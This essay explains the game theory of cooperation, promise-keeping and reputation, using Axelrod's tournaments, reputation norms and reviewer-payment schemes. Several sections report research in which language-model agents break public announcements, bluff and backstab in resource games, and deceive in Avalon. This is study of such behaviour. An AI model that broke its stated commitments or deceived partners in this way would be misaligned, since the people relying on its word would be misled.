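Either shop can secure 1 by never sending anything, so an average of 2 each qualifies. So does a lopsided arrangement in which one shop skips every third delivery and averages 2.33, while the other never skips and averages 1.33. The second shop accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. The arrangement is an equilibrium once the discount factor δ passes about 0.83. The payoffs are the same whether the first shop announces the weeks it will skip or promises stock in those weeks too and isn't believed.

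Repetition makes promise-keeping possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however long the shops expect to keep trading. If one shop never sends anything, the other loses 1 every week it sends stock, and sending it doesn't change the first shop's behavior.

A longer future makes it easier for trust to spread. Suppose a population of shops, paired at random, contains retaliators, which retaliate permanently, and defectors, which never send anything. At δ = 0.9, a retaliator earns 20 with another retaliator and 9 with a defector, while a defector earns 12 with a retaliator and 10 with another defector. Retaliators therefore do better than defectors when they make up more than a ninth of the population. At δ = 0.6, they must make up more than two-thirds of it.

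### Why tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments

The formulas do not show which rules do well against a mixture of others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this with a computer tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the threshold for permanent retaliation is again 0.5. Experts submitted 14 programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would bring. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores.

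Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after its opponent has. It won on total points by establishing cooperation with many partners, while more aggressive programs earned little from one another. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, except for a few that defected at the very end.

Axelrod then published his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. Sixty-three programs competed, and tit-for-tat won again. He said it succeeded because it was nice, retaliated promptly, forgave, did not try to outdo its partner, and was simple enough for others to understand.

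Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the entries to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times to average out the randomness in some programs' moves. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won another 31%. The other entries suited both programs, since players cooperated in 75% of all moves. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat.

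The scoring of the first tournament also favored tit-for-tat. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final, and tried all 756,756 possible splits. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, and the program that had originally come second won 30%.

### Errors, forgiveness and extortion

Suppose two shops play tit-for-tat and a courier strike stops one shop's delivery. The other retaliates, even though the failure was an accident. The first shop then retaliates in turn, and they alternate punishing each other until another error either restores cooperation or makes both stop delivering. Over a long enough match, two tit-for-tat players that make occasional errors cooperate only half the time. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 2.25 points per round instead of the 3 they would get from constant cooperation.

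When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program came only tenth but beat tit-for-tat. The test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives some defections at random, but too much generosity would invite cheating. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player in a long match gains 2 by defecting once and loses 3 if its partner retaliates in the next round. The player therefore gains nothing on average by defecting, as long as its partner forgives no more than one defection in three.

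*Win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. The rule is weak against a permanent defector, because it cooperates every second round and earns 0 each time it does.

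In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that exploit a partner systematically. An *extortionate* strategy can hold its own average gain over mutual defection at three times its partner's. The partner then earns most by cooperating fully, although the extortioner takes the larger share. But when two extortioners meet, each would have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a tournament of more than 200 strategies in which no strategy from this family reached the top ranks. A related but generous strategy came first when Knight and colleagues added it and others to the field from Axelrod's second tournament.

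Knight and colleagues also tested a field of 272 strategies. Programs trained by evolutionary algorithms or similar methods took most of the top places, and tit-for-tat was not among the first 16. Glynatsi and Knight ran 45,686 tournaments with randomly chosen fields, and in those without errors or a random end, tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down. They also recall a 2004 tournament in which a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise each other. Most of these programs gave up points to raise the scores of a few, and three of the 60 took the top places.

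The mix of opposing strategies can matter more than the theoretical threshold for cooperation. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of the match ending after each round is at most 50%. But in Glynatsi and Knight's randomly drawn sets of strategies, those that mostly defect led once that chance passed about 10%, probably because many of their opponents didn't retaliate effectively.

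### Language models in the same tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models from 2024 and 2025 play in a population with ten classic strategies. They told the models the payoffs and the chance that a match would end after each round. The population had 24 members, and strategies that scored well gained members over five phases.

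| Chance of another round (δ) | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Only the last case falls below the threshold of 0.5. In that case, Gemini grew from 2 members to 16, and GPT died out by the third phase. Gemini behaved much as the formula recommends, while GPT cooperated most in the case where the prospect of future rounds did least to support cooperation. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the population counts could easily differ in a second run. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which reports another tournament with Axelrod's payoffs, warns that a sentence in the prompt praising defection would heavily bias the play.

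*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids some of this by having the models write whole strategies, which then play as computer programs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the method with four newer models and three prompt styles. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. In a population of 12 agents, copies of high scorers were more likely to replace other agents, until only one type was left.

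When the three types started in equal numbers and made no errors, the cooperative type took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type did so in the other two. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. But when they started with 8 of the 12 places and 10% of moves went wrong, they took over in 52 to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance. Under those conditions, selection did little to favour cooperation. Shi and colleagues also note that in CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, repetition produced cooperation, but it deteriorated when agents no longer met the same partners.

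### Moves are not messages

None of these tournaments measures honesty, because the players send no messages and so have no promises to keep or break. Evidence about cooperation bears on honesty only if players can also say what they will do and their partners respond to whether they do it.

Retaliation against bad moves can encourage lying. Suppose one of the laptop shops has nothing to spare this week. If it warns its partner, neither sends anything and the shop earns 1. A partner that judges it only by deliveries then stops trading for good. If the shop falsely promises stock instead, it earns 3 and faces the same retaliation, so it does better by lying.

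Now suppose the partner retaliates only when a delivery contradicts a promise. An honest warning earns 1 this week and 2 a week afterwards, while a false promise earns 3 now and 1 a week afterwards. At δ = 0.8, the honest warning earns a total of 9 and the false promise 7. Honesty earns at least as much as lying whenever δ is at least two-thirds. A shop also gains nothing by warning when it has plenty of stock, because a week without a swap earns it 1 instead of 2.

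Players in the tournaments could also see every move, apart from the occasional error. Lies about hidden facts are harder to catch. If a shop had only a 50% chance of noticing when the other cheated, say by sending laptops with worn-out batteries, the threshold for permanent retaliation would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

### Why a known last round unravels trust

Suppose both shops know that one of them will close after the tenth swap. In week ten there are no later swaps to lose, so neither sends anything, whatever it has promised. Both can foresee this, so they know that cooperating in week nine won't be rewarded in week ten, and they cheat in week nine too. The same argument applies to week eight, and so on back to the first week. It holds for any relationship whose end both sides can foresee, including an alliance in the last turns of the board game Diplomacy.

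The argument assumes that each agent reasons backward from the last round to the first and expects the other to do the same. In practice, defection can be limited to the last few rounds. Entrants in Axelrod's first tournament knew that matches would last exactly 200 rounds, and the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint fit two programs that cooperated with nice partners for 198 rounds and then defected twice. Against tit-for-tat, each earned 600 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating throughout, because tit-for-tat retaliated in round 200. Against each other, they each earned 596. Defecting only in the last round would have earned 602 against tit-for-tat, but a partner that expected this would have had a reason to defect in round 199.

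If a match ends at random, no round is known to be the last, and the future looks the same from every round. Axelrod therefore told entrants to his second tournament that each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last. That gives δ = 0.997, or an average of about 288 further moves from any point. He had drawn five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair, but the entrants didn't know them. A random end removes the unravelling, but δ still has to exceed the threshold. Payne and Alloui-Cros's matches also ended at random, but this didn't help GPT at δ = 0.25.

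### Ten rounds of promises

Unlike the tournaments, *When Agents Lie*, the ten-round study by Shi and colleagues, had its five agents write private plans and make public announcements before they acted. They announced one after another, and after each round they saw every announcement, action and payoff. They then rated one another's trustworthiness, and the ratings went into the prompt for the next plan.

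The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. The diner's dilemma, the volunteer's dilemma and the public goods game came up earlier, though the shared pool in the public goods game grows by 50% here instead of 60%. In the El Farol game, an agent that goes to a bar gains 10 if fewer than half of the agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home gains nothing. In the tragedy of the commons, agents catch up to five fish each, and all of them get nothing if the total passes 15. In the weakest-link game, the reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes.

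The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran the same model. The average over ten rounds comes first, with the rates in the first and tenth rounds in brackets.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% (90, 92) | 26.7% (100, 21) | 98.4% (96, 98) |
| El Farol bar | 49.3% (46, 43) | 36.6% (39, 27) | 98.6% (100, 99) |
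| Tragedy of the commons | 74.2% (86, 71) | 53.8% (95, 41) | 10.1% (31, 7) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% (10, 33) | 61.9% (60, 58) | 65.7% (98, 70) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (97, 5) | 19.8% (100, 8) | 87.6% (89, 90) |
| Weakest link | 15.3% (57, 11) | 0% (0, 0) | 25.0% (72, 10) |

The extremes of 0% and 98.6% come from different models, but each model's average also varied by more than 60 percentage points from game to game, so calling any of them simply honest or dishonest would be misleading.

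All three models ended up mostly honest in the weakest-link game, which has the least conflict between players. If everyone else makes the full effort of 5, an agent that promises 5 and delivers 4 cuts its payoff from 5 to 4. Claude's agents promised and delivered full effort in every round.

In the diner's dilemma, where the expensive dish is the selfish choice, Claude agents playing only with each other broke all their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12 and 28% in later rounds. They still kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2, as they did at tables shared with GPT. GPT agents playing only with each other also ordered the expensive dish and earned 2, but they kept breaking 90 to 100% of their announcements. Everyone ordered the same dish whatever anyone announced, so lying didn't affect payoffs, and payoffs can't explain why Claude became more honest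 or why GPT didn't.

Repetition could in principle have sustained cheap orders. An agent that switches to the expensive dish while the other four order cheap earns 6.8 that round instead of 3, but if the others retaliate permanently, it earns only 2 in each later round. Cheap orders can therefore be sustained if the discount factor δ is at least 3.8/4.8, or about 0.79. The prompts did not give the number of rounds, so the agents had no stated δ to compare with this threshold. That may also be why no model's rate of broken announcements jumped in the tenth round.

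In the public goods game, the GPT and Claude groups both began almost totally dishonest and ended up keeping more than 90% of their announcements. Only the Claude group also became more cooperative. Its payoff rose from 5, which everyone gets by contributing nothing, to 6.07 out of a possible 7.5. The GPT group's payoff ended at 5.03.

### When the models are mixed

The researchers also put one or two agents running one model among agents running another. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62 each. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less, 0.23 among the GPT agents and −0.10 among the Claude agents. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

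Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding, so Llama cooperates with agents that don't intend to cooperate. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. In the groups where Llama announced first, the GPT agents deceived in 79% of cases and the Claude agents in only 14%, yet Llama lost more to Claude. Judging by the payoffs, Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half of its rounds with Claude, even though Claude had mostly announced, truthfully, that it would order the expensive one. Llama's losses to Claude seem to come more from cooperating with openly selfish partners than from believing false promises.

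Llama agents don't always earn less than their partners. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, they earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT agents. A large gap in earnings also doesn't necessarily mean that the higher earners harmed the lower earners. In the El Farol bar game, a lone Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 among four Llama agents, which earned almost nothing. But Llama agents also earned almost nothing when they played only with each other, apparently because they kept announcing that they would go to the bar and then stayed home.

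The study covers only three models and ten rounds. It is also a weak test of direct reciprocity, because an agent in a group of five can't punish only the liar. If it orders the expensive dish in retaliation, it raises the bill as much for those who kept their word as for the liar.

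## Reputation among strangers

A shop that cheats a partner it will never meet again faces no retaliation from that partner, but others may hear about it and treat the shop accordingly. This is *indirect reciprocity*, treating a partner based on how it treated others.

Picture a large network of laptop repair shops, each with its own agent. A shop that runs out of a part asks some other shop, at random, for a spare. Handing it over costs the donor c = 1 and is worth b = 4 to the shop that asked. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the favour has to come back from somebody else:

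1. Other agents see whether the donor handed over the part.
2. They judge the act good or bad by some rule.
3. They put the verdict on the donor's record.
4. When the donor needs a part itself, the next shop checks the record and refuses if it is bad.

The last step fails if the next shop can't find the record. Let q be the chance that it can, and let every shop help unless it knows of a bad record. A helpful shop earns b − c = 3 for each part it receives and each part it gives. A shop that never gives saves the cost, but it gets parts only from shops that don't know its record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping earns more when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

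**q > c/b**

In this network the threshold is 0.25. The selfish shop averages 2 at q = 0.5, less than the helpful shop's 3, but it averages 3.6 at q = 0.1. The condition is one of five in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006), each for a different way that cooperation can evolve.

The deterrence condition has the same structure, with the saved cost c as the gain g. But the loss is smaller here than when buyers distrust a seller forever. If the record shows only the latest act, a shop that refuses to help once can restore its reputation by helping the next time. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that under simple rules of this kind, a good reputation is worth exactly b in the long run, where b is the value of receiving help once.

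### Why refusing a cheat can't count as cheating

The simplest rule for step 2 is *image scoring*, which rates an agent good if it helps and bad if it refuses, no matter who asked. But if shop A punishes a known cheat by refusing to help it, A gets a bad record. Shop B then refuses A and gets a bad record too, and so on until everybody refuses everybody. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) calls this the "scoring dilemma".

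A's incentives are also wrong. When everyone knows the records, A saves 1 by refusing the cheat and loses a good reputation worth 4, so it would do better to help. But if shops help cheats to protect their own reputations, a bad record does a cheat no harm. Glynatsi and colleagues show that, in general, a rule is evolutionarily stable only if the reputation an agent gains by helping is worth more than c whenever the rule requires help and less than c whenever it requires refusal. Under image scoring, the gain is the same whoever asks, so it can't be above c for good partners and below c for bad ones.

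The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules without this flaw. They picked eight of 4,096 candidates, and these eight are now known as the *leading eight*. Each combines a way of judging with a way of acting.

| What the agent did | Verdict under image scoring | Verdict under the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | Good | Good |
| Refused a good partner | Bad | Bad |
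| Refused a bad partner, while good itself | Bad | Good |
| Helped a bad partner, while good itself | Good | Depends on the rule |
| Helped a bad partner, while bad itself | Good | Depends on the rule |
| Refused a bad partner, while bad itself | Bad | Depends on the rule |

The third row solves the problem because a good agent can now refuse to help a cheat and keep its good reputation. The first row also lets a bad agent become good by helping a good partner. Each of the last three rows can assign either a good or a bad reputation, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, as *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) explains.

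*Stern judging* is the strictest of these norms about bad partners. An agent who refuses to help a bad partner gets a good reputation, and one who helps gets a bad reputation. This norm emerged from simulated mutation and selection in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). A milder norm leaves an agent's reputation unchanged, whatever the agent does to a bad partner. The 2016 paper proposed this as a simpler alternative to the leading eight, although Glynatsi and colleagues list it as one of the eight, under the name "staying".

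All of these rules are harder for observers to apply than image scoring. Observers have to know whom the donor refused to help, not just that it refused, and they see the refusal as justified only if they agree that the other agent was bad.

### A record of promises

Under all of these rules, a shop that openly refuses to supply a part gets the same bad record as one that promises the part and never sends it, so the rules don't measure honesty. A partner that retaliates against missing deliveries, whatever was promised, has the same weakness. To reward honesty, the record has to show what an agent said it would do as well as what it did.

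Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, built a model with such a record. Two agents meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b. Before they play, each decides whether to offer a commitment to cooperate. If both offer, the commitment becomes public and each loses some payoff for making it. Everybody then sees what they do and judges keeping the commitment as good and breaking it as bad. Otherwise, nobody's reputation changes.

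An agent can commit with everyone, with nobody, or only with partners it considers good, and it can cooperate always, never, or only under a commitment, which makes nine strategies. The important ones here are the *upholder*, which commits only with good partners and keeps its word, the *naive upholder*, which commits with anyone and keeps its word, and the *faker*, which commits and then defects.

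With b = 5.5 and a cost of 1 each for committing and cooperating, two agents that do both earn 5.5 − 1 − 1 = 3.5 each. A faker that fools its partner earns 4.5 and the partner loses 2, but this ruins the faker's reputation. If observers misread 1% of what they see, an upholder commits to a faker only about one time in a hundred. The faker therefore averages less than 0.05 per meeting with upholders, who average 3.43 with each other.

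The researchers simulated 100 agents that tended to copy others with higher payoffs and sometimes switched strategy at random. In every run of the main experiment, all the agents started out never committing and never cooperating. Cooperation still rose above 70% almost everywhere that the benefit b exceeded the cost of cooperating plus the cost of the commitment. Upholders were the most common strategy at intermediate values of b.

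Fakers never disappear for good. Careful upholders sometimes misread an honest partner as dishonest and miss out on a deal. Naive upholders don't make this mistake, so they average 3.50 with each other and slowly spread. A faker gains 4.5 each time it meets a naive upholder, so fakers return. Careful upholders then do better again and drive the fakers out. As the benefit of cooperating rises, agents lose more from a missed deal, and naive upholders and fakers become more common. At the highest benefits, overall cooperation falls slightly.

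This is a model of honesty because agents are free to decline to commit. An agent that declines and then defects has misled nobody, and its record doesn't suffer. The commitment also lets observers judge an agent without knowing anything about its partner, so they don't have to decide whether a refusal to cooperate was justified. That makes the system much less sensitive to disagreements about who is good.

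The result depends on everyone knowing, without error, which agents had committed. Krellner and Han suggest that this may be why people make some promises, such as wedding vows, so publicly. The model also covers only promises about an agent's next move, which observers can check with few mistakes. A claim about a worn battery would be harder to judge. Agents using any of the nine strategies judge others by the same rule, and none can spread a false report about a rival.

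### Reinforcement learners rarely discover reputation by themselves

The agents in these simulations choose from a list of ready-made strategies and copy what works for others. Reinforcement learners have to learn from their own rewards that a good record is worth having.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten agents that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. A central authority rated every act by the stern judging rule, and the agents always saw their partner's record (q = 1). The benefit of helping was five times its cost (c/b = 0.2). The formula suggests that cooperation should be easy to sustain under these conditions, and evolutionary models of the same situation predict about 70 to 75% cooperation.

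The learners mostly defected. They did barely better than agents under a rule that gives everyone a bad record whatever they do. Even when help was worth ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%.

The formula is still correct, because it covers only whether cooperation can last once it exists. If no agent considers records, a good record has no value and refusing is the best reply. Learners begin close to that situation, because while the other agents are still behaving erratically, a helpful agent loses 1 each time it helps and can't yet see any reward for its good reputation.

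The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added agents that didn't learn and always helped good partners and refused bad ones. When these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably came to cooperate, and most adopted the same strategy. The second remedy was an "introspective" reward, which mixed an agent's real payoff with what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, partly because the agents couldn't agree on what the labels meant. If everybody helps only agents labelled "bad", stern judging labels them all bad, and they all help each other. In a population divided between the two readings, cooperation keeps failing. With both remedies together, a population with only 5% fixed agents reached at least 90% cooperation.

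Cooperation was much harder to achieve without a central authority, when the agents also had to learn how to judge one another. Half the population had to be fixed agents, and even then the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%. The learners settled on image scoring three-quarters of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues describe that outcome as stable, but by Glynatsi and colleagues' condition it wouldn't be stable among purely self-interested agents. The fixed agents and the altered reward probably sustained it.

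In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to neural-network agents that were unsure how much their interests conflicted. The uncertainty reduced cooperation, but a good rule for assigning reputations, or a similar introspective reward, restored some of it.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They derived conditions under which learners keep cooperating once they have started. When agents nearly always know each other's records, all eight of the leading rules meet these conditions if γ > c/b, where γ is the weight a learner gives to the next round's reward relative to this one's. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight. Random noise in learning may partly explain why these results differ from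 those of 2021. In a simpler game with one good and one bad equilibrium, Geng and colleagues found that agents escaped the bad one faster when they learned from smaller samples of experience.

They also tested image scoring and found that helping good partners is stable if and only if γq > c/b. With γ = 0.9, the threshold for q in the repair network would rise from 0.25 to 0.28. But the agents in that test always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones, so the test left out the choice that makes image scoring unstable, which is whether to help a bad partner.

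### Learning the rule and the behaviour together

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops both the ready-made rule and the fixed agents. In its method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before acting, it adjusts these scores using its neighbours' scores, a step the researchers call gossip. It then decides how to treat its partner, and afterwards updates the partner's score from their last two encounters. The agent learns how to score and how to act from the game's rewards, with an added pull towards its neighbours' average opinion. The program does not specify that a high score means "good".

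Ten such agents learned to cooperate in a donation game like the one between the repair shops, while standard learners without reputations ended up defecting. In a harder game, where agents move around a grid collecting coins, the improvement was moderate. Cooperation fell noticeably when the researchers removed the gossip. It never developed when they removed the updates from direct experience, which left the agents only passing around one another's guesses.

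The rules they learned look nothing like the leading eight. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected against, which looks more like taking turns than punishing cheats. In networks with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs behaved much the same, while agents at the edges cooperated more. COOPER agents also took advantage of others when they could. In a mixed population, one learned to cooperate a little less with partners that would cooperate regardless, though not so little as to ruin its reputation.

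These experiments provide no evidence about lying, because the agents make no promises and cannot misreport the scores they share with their neighbours as gossip.

### Deception games with a memory

Language-model agents can lie in words, and two studies from 2026 gave them a record of how others had behaved. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. The evil players and one good player, Merlin, know who is evil. In each round a leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. The team members then secretly choose whether to support or sabotage the mission, and a single sabotage makes it fail. The good side needs three successful missions, but it still loses if the evil side then identifies Merlin.

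After each game, the players learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. Ellawela counted words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games, then counted each agent's places on teams in the other 30. The two agents with the best reputations got 150 places, 46% more than the 103 that went to the two with the worst. Excluding the places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38%.

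Reputation seems to have affected whom the agents trusted, but it probably shouldn't have. All five ran the same model, and roles were assigned at random each game, so a player's loyalty in one game didn't predict its loyalty in the next. Some of the agents noticed this. In game 35, one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and another proposed a new pair instead of the usual trusted ones.

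The evil players could also exploit trust by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging a later one. They did this in 75% of games (9 of 12) when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, compared with 36% (27 of 76) in the other series, where the budget was low. The sample is small. The comparison is also between amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show that deceivers adapted to being remembered. They also built trust mostly to use it within the same game.

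A better test of memory is the 120 games that Ellawela played in matched sets, half with notes and half without. The evil side won 40 of 60 games with notes and 48 of 60 without. Memory may have helped the good players, but a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

Ellawela didn't count lies. The evil players had instructions to deceive, and the game rewarded them for it, so the study didn't test whether a reputation makes agents more honest.

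### A record of truthfulness, switched on and off

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question more directly. Twenty agents running GPT-5 mini each controlled some industry and some military force, and could attack their neighbours in a network to steal industry. Unsustainable industry and any military force that green industry didn't offset used up a shared stock of natural resources. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. In most runs, agents announced each turn whom they would attack next, if anyone. The researchers compared these announcements with what the agents did.

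The experiment varied whether agents had explicit permission to lie and whether they saw a summary of how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

The share of announcements that turned out false was 44% without permission to lie and 65% with it. The record of truthfulness barely changed the overall rate of false announcements. It reduced only *backstabs*, in which an agent announces peace and then attacks, and these were rare, at between 0.4% and 2% of announcements. Most false announcements were *bluffs*, in which the agent threatened an attack but didn't carry it out, or *diversions*, in which it attacked someone else. Permission to lie raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%.

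Yet the groups fared better with the record than without it.

| | Resources left, no record | Resources left, with record | Agents surviving, no record | Agents surviving, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% | 26% | 32% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% | 40% | 47% |

The share of runs in which the resources ran out fell from 13% to zero. The agents must have used the record for something, but the researchers didn't measure whether they believed truthful neighbours more or attacked liars more often, so it isn't clear what. (In CoopEval, the 2026 benchmark in which repetition helped, reputation had only weak effects on cooperation.)

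The "lies" here are mismatches between an announcement and a later action. Unlike the agents in Shi and colleagues' ten-round study, these agents wrote no private plans, so an agent that bluffed may simply have changed its mind after seeing its neighbours' forces. The low rate of backstabs is also hard to interpret without knowing how often agents announced peace, because if they seldom did, they had few such promises to break.

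The summary of truthfulness was also crude. An agent that threatened a neighbour and then left it alone lost as much credibility as one that promised peace and attacked, though the neighbour would presumably prefer the first. Krellner and Han's agents also act on a record of kept and broken promises, but in their model an agent with a bad reputation loses every deal with a careful partner. In the sustainability game, an agent with a poor record could carry on as before unless its neighbours decided to act against it.

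## False reviews, new identities and late betrayal

Agents can also cheat the reputation system itself. They may lie about one another, abandon an identity with a bad reputation for a new one, or behave well until a large deal comes up and then cheat. All of these problems have remedies, but each remedy also burdens honest agents.

### Who tells the truth about others

Suppose a buyer asks a laptop seller about an honest rival. If the seller slanders the rival, it gains extra trade worth 1 on average, and the buyer loses 4 by missing a good supplier. A seller that values the buyer's payoff at a fraction k of its own tells the truth when 4k ≥ 1, so k must be at least 0.25. A seller that cares nothing about the buyer has k = 0 and lies, while two agents that buy for the same company have k = 1 and no reason to mislead each other. The gossiper's feelings about the subject of the gossip matter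 too. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that a restaurant owner's friends may praise mediocre food.

Most reviewers have finished with the seller and gain nothing from the next buyer's choice. Writing a review also takes time, but people often do it anyway. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample from 1999 in which more than half of eBay transactions received feedback.

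Fear of retaliation is a bigger problem when both sides review each other. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trader deserved it. Users apparently held back because they expected a negative review in return.

Silence of this kind lowers the detection probability q. If a laptop seller loses 8 when exposed, as at δ = 0.8, and reviews expose half of all lies, the expected loss from a lie is 4, which is enough to deter a lie that gains 3. If fear then silences half of the reviewers who would have exposed a lie, the expected loss falls to 2 and lying becomes profitable. A platform can reduce the fear by hiding each review until both sides have written one, but this delays the first warning, and the seller can go on cheating until it is published.

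### Paying reviewers to predict one another

A platform that can't test batteries can still compare reviews. The obvious scheme is to pay reviewers who agree with each other, but this goes wrong when most experiences are good.

Miller and colleagues give an example that fits the laptop market. A laptop model is equally likely to be good or poor. A good model gives 85% of its buyers a good experience, and a poor one gives 45% of its buyers a good experience. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect a poor model, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the platform pays reviewers for agreeing with the next buyer, the disappointed buyer does best to report a good experience.

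Their alternative, *peer prediction*, pays a reviewer according to how well its report predicts the next one. The platform first calculates the chance that the next buyer has a good experience, which is 71% if the reviewer had a good one and 54% if the reviewer had a bad one. When the next review arrives, the platform pays the first reviewer more if its report had made that review look likely. In the table, the payment is the natural logarithm of the implied probability, plus 1.24 to keep it from going below zero.

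| First reviewer reports | Payment if the next report is good | Payment if the next report is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good experience | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bad experience | 0.62 | 0.46 |

If the next reviewer is honest, a disappointed buyer expects 0.54 × 0.62 + 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.55 from telling the truth and 0.54 × 0.90 = 0.49 from lying. A satisfied buyer expects 0.64 from telling the truth and 0.57 from lying. Telling the truth is therefore a best reply to an honest reviewer, even though the platform never finds out which laptops are good.

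Unfortunately, honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Reviewers can also all give the same report regardless of their experience, which makes the reviews worthless. If everybody always reports a good experience, each reviewer gets 0.90, more than the average of 0.61 when all are honest, and anyone who reports a bad experience gets only 0.62. If everybody always reports a bad one, each gets 0.46 and a lone dissenter gets nothing.

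Miller and colleagues suggest making reviewers fund one another's payments, so that the group as a whole can't profit from collusion. Universal praise then earns no bonus, but it is still an equilibrium because a lone dissenter loses. They also suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reviews looks suspicious.

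Bribes force the platform to pay even more. In the example, a disappointed buyer gains only about 0.06 by reviewing honestly. If the seller offers 0.60 for a good review, the platform has to make all its payments about ten times as large to compete.

Peer prediction can catch liars only if one buyer's experience is informative about the next buyer's. That is a reasonable assumption for a laptop model of fixed quality, but Miller and colleagues warn that it could fail when a seller varies its service strategically. If a seller picks its victims one at a time, a cheated buyer's honest report may be no better than a false one at predicting the next review.

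### What a new name costs

Even accurate reviews do little good if an exposed seller can open a new account. Let K be the full cost of a new identity, including any fee and the earnings lost while buyers still distrust the newcomer. An exposed seller can either live with its bad name or pay K and start again, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. Exposure therefore never costs more than K, and the deterrence condition becomes

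**g ≤ q × min(K, δ(v − u)/(1 − δ))**

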